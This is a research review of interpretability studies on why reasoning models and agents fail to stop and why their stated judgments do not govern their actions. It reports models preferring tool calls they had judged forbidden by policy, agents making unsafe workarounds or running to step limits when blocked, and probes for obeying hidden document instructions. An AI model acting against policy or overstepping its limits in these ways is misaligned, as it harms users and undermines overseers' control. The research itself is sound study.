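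The researcher thinks the circuit compares the stated answer with one the model has computed internally. More simply, it may compare the stated answer with earlier text, since the model may already have written the number in its working by the commitment point. The wrong number could also prevent stopping by making another continuation more likely. If a calculation gives 723 and the next sentence gives the final answer as 500, the natural next word begins a correction. That word could outscore the end-of-thinking token even if the token's own score stayed the same. The model would then keep thinking because of competition between tokens, not because a gate had suppressed the end-of-thinking token. Comparing that token's logit after the right and wrong numbers would help distinguish competition from gating.

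The location of the circuit is also less certain than the 40% figure suggests. Late layers contribute directly to the logits, so they can supply most of a token's logit even if the comparison happens earlier. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on a number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, attention heads might similarly make the comparison and pass the result to the late MLPs.

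The 99% result gives little evidence about where the comparison happens, because copying a full state, especially from a late layer, carries over most of what determines the next token. The weak effect of single directions is more informative. It suggests that the trigger is a pattern across many directions rather than one quantity that builds up to a threshold.

The researcher found the same kind of circuit at a similar depth in Qwen3-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral-Small on the harder MATH-500 problems. These are all small models by current standards. No fuller paper or independent replication appears to exist.

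### Does stating the answer end the thinking?

The circuit could explain much of the extra thinking. Nothing makes the model state its answer once the answer settles, so it keeps reasoning until it happens to write the answer down. If this is right, a model should state its answer late and stop soon afterwards.

Lorup's data fit the first half of that prediction. A text search found the points where Qwen3.5-9B explicitly stated its final answer and did not later state a different one. Only 8 to 10% of the thinking came after such a statement, compared with 54 to 64% after the commitment point.

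The second half fits less well. On the broader set, 41% of the runs contained no such statement before the end, although only about 5% had run out of tokens. Unless the search missed many answers that were worded differently, the model often stopped without stating one. When it did state its answer early, it went on to write another 2,100 or so tokens on average, whereas the circuit should have ended the thinking almost at once. A few very long runs could account for much of that average. Still, this larger model seems able to stop without a matching statement, and making one doesn't seem to reliably cause it to stop.

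Other experiments insert the end-of-thinking token without waiting for the model to state an answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested two methods that insert the token once the model's intermediate answers look confident or consistent. The model should then write its answer, but QwQ-32B often continued to reason and later produced a second end-of-thinking token, in 34% of cases with one method and 23% with the other. Qwen3-14B did so in less than 3% of cases.

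In R1-Distill-14B, a second end-of-thinking token became more common as the methods removed more of the thinking. On MATH-500, this second token never appeared when the model had ended its thinking by itself. Also on MATH-500, the model had rarely written a final answer in the requested format before the inserted token, but it often wrote one just before the second. This would be expected if the model stops reasoning after stating an answer and the token normally just marks that it has stopped.

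Koh and colleagues suggest another cause: later tokens attend too little to the inserted one. They added a constant to the attention scores for that token, which makes every later position attend to it more. Only 4.5 to 22.2% of the R1-Distill-14B runs that had produced a second token still did so, depending on the benchmark. However, accuracy in these runs fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on MATH-500 and from 84.1% to 68.2% on GSM8K, so the model had needed some of the reasoning that the intervention removed.

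A more direct approach is to ask the model to answer earlier. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise reaching a usable answer early. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the median length of its thinking fell from 1,083 to 679 tokens. The share of runs that finished within 512 tokens with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%.

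Asking for an early answer may have helped shorten the thinking, since another prompt that asked for concision and announced a token limit shortened it by only 12 to 17%. But the early-answer prompt also asked for concision, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from stating the answer sooner. Inserting the model's own answer sentence is a cleaner test because it changes nothing else.

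### Stopping by countdown

A model can also carry information about when to stop without a gate. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then output an end token. These networks pass a single internal state from one step to the next, and they learned to keep a count of the steps remaining. For example, when a network has two copies left to finish and has written three symbols of one of them, 2 × 8 − 3 = 13 steps remain.

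When the same number of steps remained in the same sequence, the network's state was nearly the same whether the original instruction had asked for three copies or four. Dräger then learned a transformation that changes the state at the start of a copy to what it would be with one fewer copy left, and kept the rest of the network unchanged. On new sequences, the network stopped one copy earlier and reproduced the whole shortened output correctly in 94.4% of cases, so the count of remaining copies determines when the network stops.

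The end token's margin was negative throughout the copying, although the network's state already determined when it would stop. A probe could have read the stopping time from that state long before it affected the output. The margin was negative because the time to stop had not arrived, not because a gate was suppressing the end token. A late jump in the margin, like the one in Qwen3-1.7B, is therefore not by itself evidence of a gate.

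Dräger also trained linear state space models, in which each step changes the state by a fixed linear rule. In these models, the count affects the end token through 64 rotating components that mostly cancel out during copying and line up near the stopping time. Adding one fixed direction to the state could set the number of copies to anything from one to five, even though five was more than the models had seen in training. In the tests, 91 to 97% of the outputs were completely correct. A random direction of the same size almost never worked.

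The results with inserted answers are evidence against a countdown in Qwen3-1.7B, because whether a countdown ends should not depend on which number a sentence states. Dräger's networks received an explicit count and copied a fixed sequence, so they show only that a countdown can control stopping. Language model agents may still have learned looser countdowns, such as a usual number of checks after an edit. Such an agent would keep working for several steps after a correct patch, even though nothing was blocking its completion signal.

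### Signals that early-exit methods can read

Early-exit methods try to end a model's thinking when further thinking is unlikely to help. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on the final-layer activations to detect when the model has first reached the answer it will eventually give, and ends the thinking when most of the last ten predictions are positive. This shortened the thinking by 14 to 55% on average across four benchmarks. Datta and colleagues used a simpler linear probe to predict whether the answer the model would give if forced to stop already matched its final one. With Qwen3-4B, this saved 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

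These results show that the activations contain a usable signal that the model has reached an answer, but they don't show that the model uses this signal to stop. The classifier in *TERMINATOR* is a full transformer layer, so it may compute something the original model never computes. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that the gap between reaching an answer and stopping varies with task difficulty, so such a signal may also partly reflect how easy the question is.

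Other methods watch the score of the end-of-thinking token. *ThinkBrake* (2025) inserts the token when its margin becomes small, on the theory that the margin narrows as useful reasoning ends. *The Evolution of Thought* (Wei, 2026) tracks how highly the token ranks among possible next tokens, and cuts token use by up to 44% without losing accuracy. Such methods can work even if the margin stays far below zero until the last sentence. If the margin rises from −12 to −6, an outside program can detect the change, even though the model's chance of stopping at that point is still only about 0.25%.

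Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, blame the sampling method rather than the network. They argue that the usual ways of choosing tokens keep models from ending their thinking in time, and that reasoning paths selected by the model's overall confidence end sooner and more decisively. However, selecting a different path also changes the text, so the selected paths may end sooner just because they state their answers earlier. Sampling is an unlikely explanation for Qwen3-1.7B, where the margin was so low that hardly any sampling method would have ended the thinking.

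### From ending a thought to ending a task

An agent usually thinks before each action, so it may end its thinking dozens of times in one run. Each time, the end-of-thinking token leads to an action, usually another tool call. A termination circuit could therefore work correctly at every step while the agent continues for 50 steps after fixing the bug it was assigned.

Thinking may have little influence on whether the agent chooses the stop action. When Datta and colleagues asked models to select one tool from a fixed set, the models nearly always made the same choice before and after thinking. If the choice between stopping and continuing works the same way, the agent usually decides to keep working before it starts thinking. But selecting a tool for a single request is easier than judging whether a long task is complete, and in *Why2Speak* the decision to act or abstain settled only at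 the end.

An agent's claim about what it has done is also harder for it to check than a numerical answer. A model solving a maths problem can compare "723" with its working. A coding agent's claim that it has fixed a bug depends on code and test results spread over a long context, and the agent may have no single internal answer to compare it with.

Even so, if agents have a gate similar to the termination circuit, making an agent state its result earlier should make it stop earlier, provided the statement matches what the agent has found. Researchers can test this prediction.

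The evidence so far is mixed. The procurement agent booked a step again just after stating that the step was done. The decision models that read a false claim of success often stopped or moved on even though the step had failed, so an unchecked statement can encourage a model to stop. Neither experiment inserted an agent's own true statement into its thinking.

Researchers could do this with coding agents, testing the code after every edit. They would take the sentence an agent uses to report its result at the end of a run, such as "The date parser now handles leap years and all tests pass", and insert it at different points in the run.

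| Inserted sentence | If a gate checks the result | If any claim of success encourages stopping |
|---|---|---|
| True result, after the tests pass | Stops | Stops |
| A different result, after the tests pass | Continues | Stops |
| The eventual result, before the fix works | Continues | Stops |
| A neutral remark, after the tests pass | Continues | Continues |

The researchers would need to measure both the margin of the stop action during the next few steps and whether the agent stopped, since an agent might reasonably run one more test first. If the true result did not raise the margin, the explanation for overthinking in maths problems would probably not apply to agents. If the margin rose but the agent still continued, a strong tendency to continue would be a better explanation than a closed gate.

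## Judgments and beliefs that do not govern the action

A model can state a correct judgment and then act against it, as the procurement agent did when it booked a step it had just described as done. In 2026, several groups looked inside models to find out why. They studied questions whose answers researchers can control, such as whether a policy forbids a tool call or which move an opponent is likely to make, rather than the judgment that a task is complete.

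### Judging a tool call and choosing one

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed three open-weight models in a simulated workspace. Each scenario contains a user's task, some facts and a set of tools. In one version, the model judges a proposed tool call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chooses the next tool call itself. The most important scenarios are those where the call would work but the policy forbids it, for instance because the recipient is not authorized to receive the data.

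In all 60 test scenarios of this kind, Gemma3-27B correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred that call to the alternatives. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did the same in 35 scenarios and Qwen3-32B in 16.

The researchers measured each preference as a margin. The judgment margin is the log probability of ALLOW minus that of BLOCK. For the action margin, they gave each candidate call a score, which is the average log probability of its tokens, and calculated

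action margin = score of the forbidden call − log(sum of e^score over the alternatives)

Suppose the forbidden call scores −0.2 and two alternatives score −0.9 and −1.6. The exponentials of the alternatives' scores sum to 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61, and the logarithm of that sum is −0.5, so the margin is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a forbidden call, a lower value is safer on both margins. The action margin compares a fixed list of calls, so the experiments measure which of those calls the models prefer, not what they would do in a long run.

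The model still has the information when it turns from judging to acting, so losing it is unlikely to explain why the judgment doesn't govern the action. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the judgment version and applied them, unchanged, to the action version. They removed words such as ALLOW and BLOCK from the scenarios and tested the probes on kinds of policy that were absent from the training data. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results.

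The judgment may not be present in quite the same form, however. In a separate check of one layer of Qwen, the transferred probe ranked permitted and forbidden actions perfectly but classified them no better than chance, because the scores had shifted relative to its threshold. Adjusting the threshold raised its accuracy to 97%. A later layer that read the same direction with a fixed threshold could misclassify actions in the same way, even without a gate, but nobody has tested this.

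### Steering the judgment and steering the action

Chen and colleagues then looked for the directions that control each margin. For every training scenario, they calculated which small change to the activations would push the judgment towards BLOCK fastest, and averaged these changes into a judgment direction. They found an action direction in the same way, using the action margin. They then added each direction, scaled to the same size, to the activations at the last token of new prompts.

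| Model | Judgment direction: effect on judgment | Judgment direction: effect on action | Action direction: effect on action | Judgment direction's effect on action, as share of action direction's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.00199 | 0.09507 | 2.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 42.66 | −0.00165 | 0.04567 | 3.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 6.52 | 0.00066 | 0.06405 | 1.0% |

*Positive effects are safer: towards BLOCK, or away from the forbidden call. The last column ignores the sign.*

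In Qwen, the judgment direction lowered the action margin by an average of 0.00199 per token, which is 2.1% of the action direction's 0.09507. If the forbidden call and a single alternative are each 20 tokens long, the action direction's effect adds up to 1.9, which cuts the odds of the forbidden call to about a seventh of their original value. The judgment direction's effect adds up to 0.04, which cuts the odds by only 4%. Gemma's ratio of 3.6% is misleading because its judgment direction moved the action slightly the wrong way.

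The percentages may understate the judgment direction's effect because they compare it with the action direction, which is by construction close to the most effective one available. Almost any other direction would look weak beside it. A random direction is a fairer comparison, and the next experiment included one.

### Judgment and action in the same text

In the next experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the model a text in which "Safety judgment: BLOCK" came before "Final action:". They steered the model's activations just before the word BLOCK, kept the word itself fixed, and measured which action the model then chose.

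In Qwen, steering along the judgment direction moved the judgment margin by 4.17 towards BLOCK but lowered the later action margin by only 0.0009. Steering along a random direction of the same size raised the action margin by 0.0004, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Steering along the action direction at the later position lowered the action margin by 0.0435. Gemma and Mistral showed the same pattern, with no reliable difference between the judgment direction and a random one.

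But fixing the word rules out the most obvious way for a judgment to affect the action, which is for the model to write its verdict and then read it. Changing the written verdict in the prompt from ALLOW to BLOCK lowered the action margin by 0.132 in Qwen, 0.099 in Gemma and 0.152 in Mistral. All three effects are larger than those of the action directions in the table.

A further experiment replaced the model's whole state rather than steering it along a direction. Just before the model's judgment, the researchers substituted the state from a matching scenario with the opposite policy. In Mistral, 10 of 120 replacements changed the verdict. When the model then received its new verdict as text, its action preference shifted by 0.135 in the corresponding direction. Where the verdict stayed the same, the action preference barely moved. The judgment therefore seems to influence the action mainly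 once it is in the text, much as the models in the termination experiments stopped thinking only after they had written their answer.

### How far the two kinds of control overlap

A single average direction could miss other directions that encode the judgment. Chen and colleagues therefore found the 16 directions that best summarised the judgment results across training scenarios, and another 16 for the action results. Each set spans a subspace, as two directions span a plane. The overlap between two subspaces ranges from 0% when they are at right angles to 100% when they are identical.

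At layer 32, the judgment and action subspaces in Qwen overlapped by 2.5%. Qwen's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so two random 16-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 16 / 5,120 = 0.31% on average. The measured overlap is eight times that but still small, and noise in the estimates does not explain why it is low. When the researchers split the training data in half and estimated each subspace separately on each half, the two estimates of the judgment subspace overlapped by 53% and the two estimates of the action subspace by 55%, averaged over the layers they tested.

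They then divided Qwen's action direction into a part inside the judgment subspace and a part at right angles to it, and rescaled both to the same size. The outside part lowered the action margin by 0.1225 and the inside part by 0.0110. Most of the control over the action therefore lies outside the judgment subspace, although the inside part had about a tenth as much effect as the outside part. In a later layer of Gemma, the overlap rose to 7.1%, but the action direction had almost no effect there. Overlap between the directions is therefore not enough to show that judgment and action share their controls.

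This arrangement resembles the monkeys' preparatory activity, most of which lay in directions that do not drive the muscles.

The judgment direction is the one that most efficiently changes the choice between the words ALLOW and BLOCK, so it might change the word without changing the model's assessment of the policy. In that case, it would probably not affect the action. The replaced states avoid this problem because the model produced them naturally. In Qwen, however, they hardly changed the judgment either, so their failure to change the action is weak evidence that judgment does not govern action in that model.

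### Separating a bad action from an uncertain belief

An agent can choose badly because it is unsure of its situation or because it fails to act on what it has registered. Okcu and colleagues separated these two causes in a grid world where gpt-oss-20b needs a key to pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model sees the whole grid and whether it has the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasons, then moves left, right, up or down.

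Probes estimated what the activations encoded about the agent's position, the key and the door. A second model, fitted to the agent's own choices, estimated how much the agent valued each situation. The researchers illustrate the calculation with a made-up decision in which the agent moves right:

- The move it made has an expected value of 2.47 under its beliefs.
- The best single move under the same beliefs, up, has an expected value of 3.95.
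- If the agent could learn its exact situation before choosing, it could expect 5.34.

The total regret is 5.34 − 2.47 = 2.87. Of this, 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48 is the belief-action gap, the loss from not acting on the belief. The remaining 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39 is the value of information, the loss from being uncertain.

The same distinction would be useful for agents that continue after finishing a task, because a closed gate, weak coupling or a strong tendency to continue would all appear as a belief-action gap. Checking is justified when the information it provides is worth the extra effort.

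Okcu and colleagues compared the model's moves after reasoning with its moves when it had to answer immediately. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, while the value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The actions became more consistent with the decoded beliefs even though the beliefs became less precise. On situations absent from the probes' training data, the share of exact positions the probes identified fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

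The estimated values are the weak point, because the value model predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from attributing the wrong preferences to the agent, and part of the improvement may come from the value model fitting better after reasoning.

More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers separately asked the model whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time. But three cases are very few, and the question may have led the model to work out that the direction was blocked when it had not considered this while choosing.

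### When the choice settles, and what can still change it

Okcu and colleagues located where the model commits to a move by forcing it to choose at up to 80 points in its reasoning. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning text also settled on a move, the forced choice nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

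The preference formed gradually. On average, the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the preferred move changed six times before the agent committed. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference had an 8.9% chance of changing again.

Corrections to the model's beliefs about the grid rarely explained these changes. The model answered six questions about its surroundings before and after each of 682 changes in its preferred move. In only 14 cases, at least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were right both before and after. The questions covered only the adjacent walls, the key and the door, so the answers would not reveal a mistake in planning the route.

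The researchers then tried to change the model's choice by inserting a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second-choice move was correct.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Share of cases that switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases. Reasoning taken from a different decision also had a strong influence. When the researchers combined it with the original grid, the model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that reasoning had led to, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally made. By contrast, steering had produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, and replacing the whole twelve-token state had done so in 20.8%.

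The comparison favours the sentence because it always named the second choice, which needed the smallest shift to become the first. Even so, text clearly changes the action much more easily than these activation edits do.

The sentence adds new content by recommending a move the model did not prefer, so it does not seem to work by opening a gate to release an existing decision. Ordinary competition between moves would also explain why the sentence works less often when the model is confident. If only two moves matter, a probability of 0.7 for the preferred move is a lead of 0.85 logits, and 0.95 is a lead of 2.9. A sentence that added about 3 logits to the second choice would overturn almost every preference with a probability below 0.95 but only some of those above it.

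### A gap that appears without any intervention

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a belief-action gap without editing any activations. In their simplest game, a model and an opponent each choose A or B every round. The opponent plays each letter with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The prompt gives the payoffs and the results of earlier rounds.

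A linear probe estimated that probability from the model's activations. In about 95% of games, always choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, this strategy would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. A badly chosen steering direction cannot explain this result because no steering was used.

The opponent's strategy is close to the frequency of its past moves, and a probe that used only the raw history estimated it nearly as well. The safest conclusion from the gap is that the models made poor use of easily available information. The gap does not show that they had formed a belief and then held it back.

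Part of the reason was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference followed the letter when Sobotka and colleagues changed the labels. A similarly strong tendency to make one more tool call could override an agent's evidence that its task is complete. Stating the probe's estimate in the prompt reduced the preference for A somewhat but did not consistently improve the payoffs. GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap reappeared in games with three.

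Making an unnecessary tool call resembles continuing to act after finishing a task. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each model every arithmetic problem ten times without a calculator, and counted the tool as unnecessary if all ten answers were right. Qwen3-8B answered 3,422 of 4,000 problems correctly all ten times, but used the calculator on 1,526 of those when it was available. Qwen3-4B and two Llama models more often made the opposite mistake of answering without a calculator when they needed one.

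Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the late layers, at the last token before the output, the two probe directions were nearly at right angles. Most mismatches between tool need and tool use arose between recognizing the need and acting on it, not in the recognition itself.

However, the angle between two probes is weak evidence about what drives the output. Tiwari and colleagues found only about 12% overlap between the features most aligned with their truth probe and those that most affected the model's answers. Using a calculator may also be a low-effort way to guard against mistakes on problems the model can already solve, so some of the 1,526 calls may have been justified.

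### Decisions that steering does change

Other experiments have steered tool calls successfully. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models' decisions to call a tool or answer without one. A linear probe could predict the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks. The AUC dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end.

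They then steered the model using the average difference between its activations before tool calls and its activations before other replies. They added this difference to induce calls and subtracted it to prevent them.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

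*Results at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on.*

Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. When steering did change a decision, the models often produced reasons for the new choice. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action and made the call.

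The experiment does not show that the decision is final before the reasoning begins. Esakkiraja and colleagues also added the direction throughout the reasoning and the answer, so the change could have happened at any point. The early probe may also partly be detecting whether the prompt offers a suitable tool, which predicts the decision even if the model has not yet made it.

Two other studies found directions that changed models' tool calls. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed which tool a model called in 56 to 78% of held-out pairs, across eight models. The tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues derived from coding requests also worked for web searches, database queries and emails. After they adjusted its size for each kind of task, adding it produced a call in all 300 test cases and subtracting it prevented one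 in all 300.

These successes are compatible with the failures in *Says Block, Still Acts*. The successful directions all come from differences in the call that the model makes or is asked to make, so they correspond to that paper's action directions, which also worked. The directions that failed came from the model's judgment about the situation. A completion probe also detects a fact about the situation. If steering along the probe's direction did not stop an agent, that would fit weak coupling, and the tool-call vector could still stop the same agent.

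### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of features a probe can learn from its training data. Some detect a behaviour in text the model has already written, while others predict whether the behaviour will occur.

The study covered four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing a request and obeying an instruction hidden in a document. After each sentence, the model finished its response ten times, and the activations at that sentence were labelled with the fraction of completions in which the behaviour followed. If it followed in seven of the ten, the label would be 0.7, even if the text so far contained no sign of the behaviour.

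Probes trained on these labels identified the more likely outcome with 64 to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared, were much worse at predicting it from sentences in the reasoning, although the gap narrowed towards the end. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent likely future behaviour differently from behaviour that has already appeared. But the probes trained on final answers were not trained on any activations from the reasoning, so their lower accuracy may partly reflect the change in text.

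If recognising completion is distinct from preparing to stop, a probe trained on whether code passes its tests could detect completion without predicting whether the agent is about to stop. Researchers could train a second probe on how often the agent stops within its next few steps. If the first probe's output stayed high for a long period while the second's stayed low, the problem would lie between recognising completion and preparing to stop.

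Kortukov and colleagues also used their predictive probes to steer the model's text without changing its activations. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and a program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted chance of the behaviour. On questions offering a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger later one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B originally chose the immediate reward 46.2% of the time. Selecting sentences changed this to 5.1% or 88.9%, depending on the direction of steering. This is further evidence that text strongly influences later choices, but it does not show that the model uses the features the probe reads.

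### What a failed steering attempt can show

Steering may have failed because the direction was poorly chosen, which is a particular concern for the grid-world result. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no steering direction already known to work in gpt-oss-20b, so they could not check that their method could change the model's actions.

Other studies suggest that this model is difficult to steer. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they judged that a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token, needed a different technique. When Kortukov and colleagues steered its activations, its output broke down in nearly all examples for three of the six behaviours, although selecting sentences still worked. Steering did work for the other three, where it had a stronger effect than selecting sentences. Given this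 difficulty, the 3.6% success rate is poor evidence that gpt-oss-20b does not use its preference for a move.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a check on its steering method failed, so it treats the result as uninterpretable and draws no conclusion about whether the decoded answer affected the model's behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues that failed steering can still support a limited conclusion. If pushing along the direction that a probe reads has no effect, steering may still be possible, but the failure is evidence against the assumption that a good direction for reading is also a good one for steering.

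Where a model is edited also matters. According to *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model represented agreement with a fact differently from compliance with the user, but adding a direction to the residual stream could not change one without changing the other. Editing individual attention heads might change them separately.

*Says Block, Still Acts* is less open to this objection. In the experiment with judgment and action in the same text, the judgment direction moved the judgment towards BLOCK in all 60 test scenarios for every model, and the action direction changed the action, so both directions can influence the model. It is unclear whether the judgment direction changes the model's assessment or only its choice of word.

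### Testing for a gate

With a gate, unlike with weak coupling, some condition should make the same steering more effective, as the toy formula showed. In one experiment suited to telling the two apart, Chen and colleagues wrote either ALLOW or BLOCK in the prompt and measured how much steering the judgment changed the action in each case.

| Model | Effect of judgment steering with ALLOW written | Effect with BLOCK written |
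|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0070 | 0.0017 |
| Gemma3-27B | −0.0109 | 0.0009 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.0067 | 0.0026 |

*Positive effects move the model away from the forbidden call.*

The written word BLOCK seems to act as a new input rather than release the judgment that the model already represents. If it opened a gate for that judgment, the effect should be much larger in the last column, but in Qwen and Mistral it is smaller. In Gemma, the effect in the wrong direction disappears, leaving almost no effect. These results support weak coupling, the explanation that Chen and colleagues also favour.

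The experiment tested only one possible release condition, at one layer of each model, so a gate that responds to a different condition could still exist. None of these studies found a component that holds back a judgment until a condition changes. The nearest candidates are the features that Gong and colleagues found, but they hold back a tool call, not a judgment.

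## Adding a stop from outside the model

Researchers can also test why agents continue by giving them another way to stop, using a program to end the run, or retraining the model. None of these methods requires editing activations. If an agent continues because it has no suitable stop action, adding one should shorten the run. If the agent's extra checks are justified, ending the run early should make its work worse.

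### Agents that cannot finish

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a new stop action to agents that could not complete their task. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 bug-fixing tasks and adds one of twelve problems to the environment. Six of the problems are lasting barriers that only outside help can remove, such as source files the agent has no permission to edit. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

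The researchers measured how long agents continued after they should have known they were stuck, counting from the step at which the run contained enough evidence. A program finds this step by applying a written rule for each problem to the agent's commands and their output. If the agent cannot edit the source files, the run must contain a refused edit, plus either a sign that another user owns the files or a refused attempt to change the permissions. For a missing software package, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it. A lost connection counts only after three failures in a row, because a temporary version of the same fault clears after two. These rules establish what is in the agent's context, but not what its activations encode.

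Under the lasting barriers, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. Even so, 33.5% of the runs continued to the step limit.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs with a tool for escalating to a human and an instruction to use it for lasting problems with the environment. They compared pairs of runs in which the agent had sufficient evidence in both. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of tool calls after the evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share with unsafe workarounds after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The evidence arrived at almost the same step as before, so the change was in what the agents did afterwards.

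| Model | Reached limit without tool | Reached limit with tool | Calls after evidence without tool | Change in calls with tool | Runs that escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 66.0 | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 67.9 | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 59.5 | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 56.2 | −42.4 | 93.7% |
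| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 11.1 | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 10.5 | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 21.9 | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 14.6 | −0.9 | 19.7% |

*Lasting barriers only.*

The ordinary completion call already lets an agent stop and mark its work as unverified, but several models seem not to have treated this as an acceptable way to stop. Qwen3-Coder-30B usually ended its runs that way, so it rarely reached the limit and the new tool had almost no effect on it. Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5 hardly ever did, perhaps because the call is named "task_complete" and the task was not complete. The models received the new tool and the instruction together, so the instruction alone might have been enough.

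An agent can choose a new option without any change to the old ones. Suppose the logit for continuing is 3 higher than the logit for the completion call but 1 lower than the logit for the escalation call. The agent will usually escalate even though nothing has released the completion call, so a gate isn't needed to explain the result.

One of the twelve problems is closer to a finished task, because the reported bug is already absent. The agent has sufficient evidence once it has run code that shows this. Without the escalation tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the limit in 54.9% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 42.2%. With the tool, the share across all models was about the same, so a tool meant for stuck agents does not seem to help agents that have nothing left to do. The instruction covered only problems with the environment, which gave agents little reason to escalate here.

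For Qwen3-Coder-30B, Chen and colleagues also tried a reminder. When a run contained, for example, a refused edit, a file owned by another user and a refused permission change, the scaffold listed these observations in a message. The message prompted the model to consider what work was still possible and included a partly completed request for help. On new tasks with five of the lasting barriers, escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs. In runs where the model could not edit the source files, they rose from 4 to 79 of 102.

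The reminder repeated evidence that was already in the context. It therefore resembles an event that would reveal a gate, one that increases a signal's effect without changing the signal. However, the reminder also suggested a way to end the run, which might have encouraged the model to escalate regardless of the evidence. Sending the same reminder in runs without a barrier would distinguish these explanations, but the scaffold never did so.

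Agents with the escalation tool also sometimes stopped too soon. When the environment failed for two calls and then recovered, they escalated in 10 of 816 runs, each time without having changed any code.

### What the extra work is worth

Cim and colleagues measured how much work follows a correct patch. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, calculated what would have happened if the agents had stopped earlier, using about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. For most of these runs, they reran the recorded commands without calling the model and saved the patch after each command. They then scored the patches with the hidden tests. A rule that only ends a run doesn't change the steps before it, so they could work out what the agent would have submitted and how much the rule would have saved.

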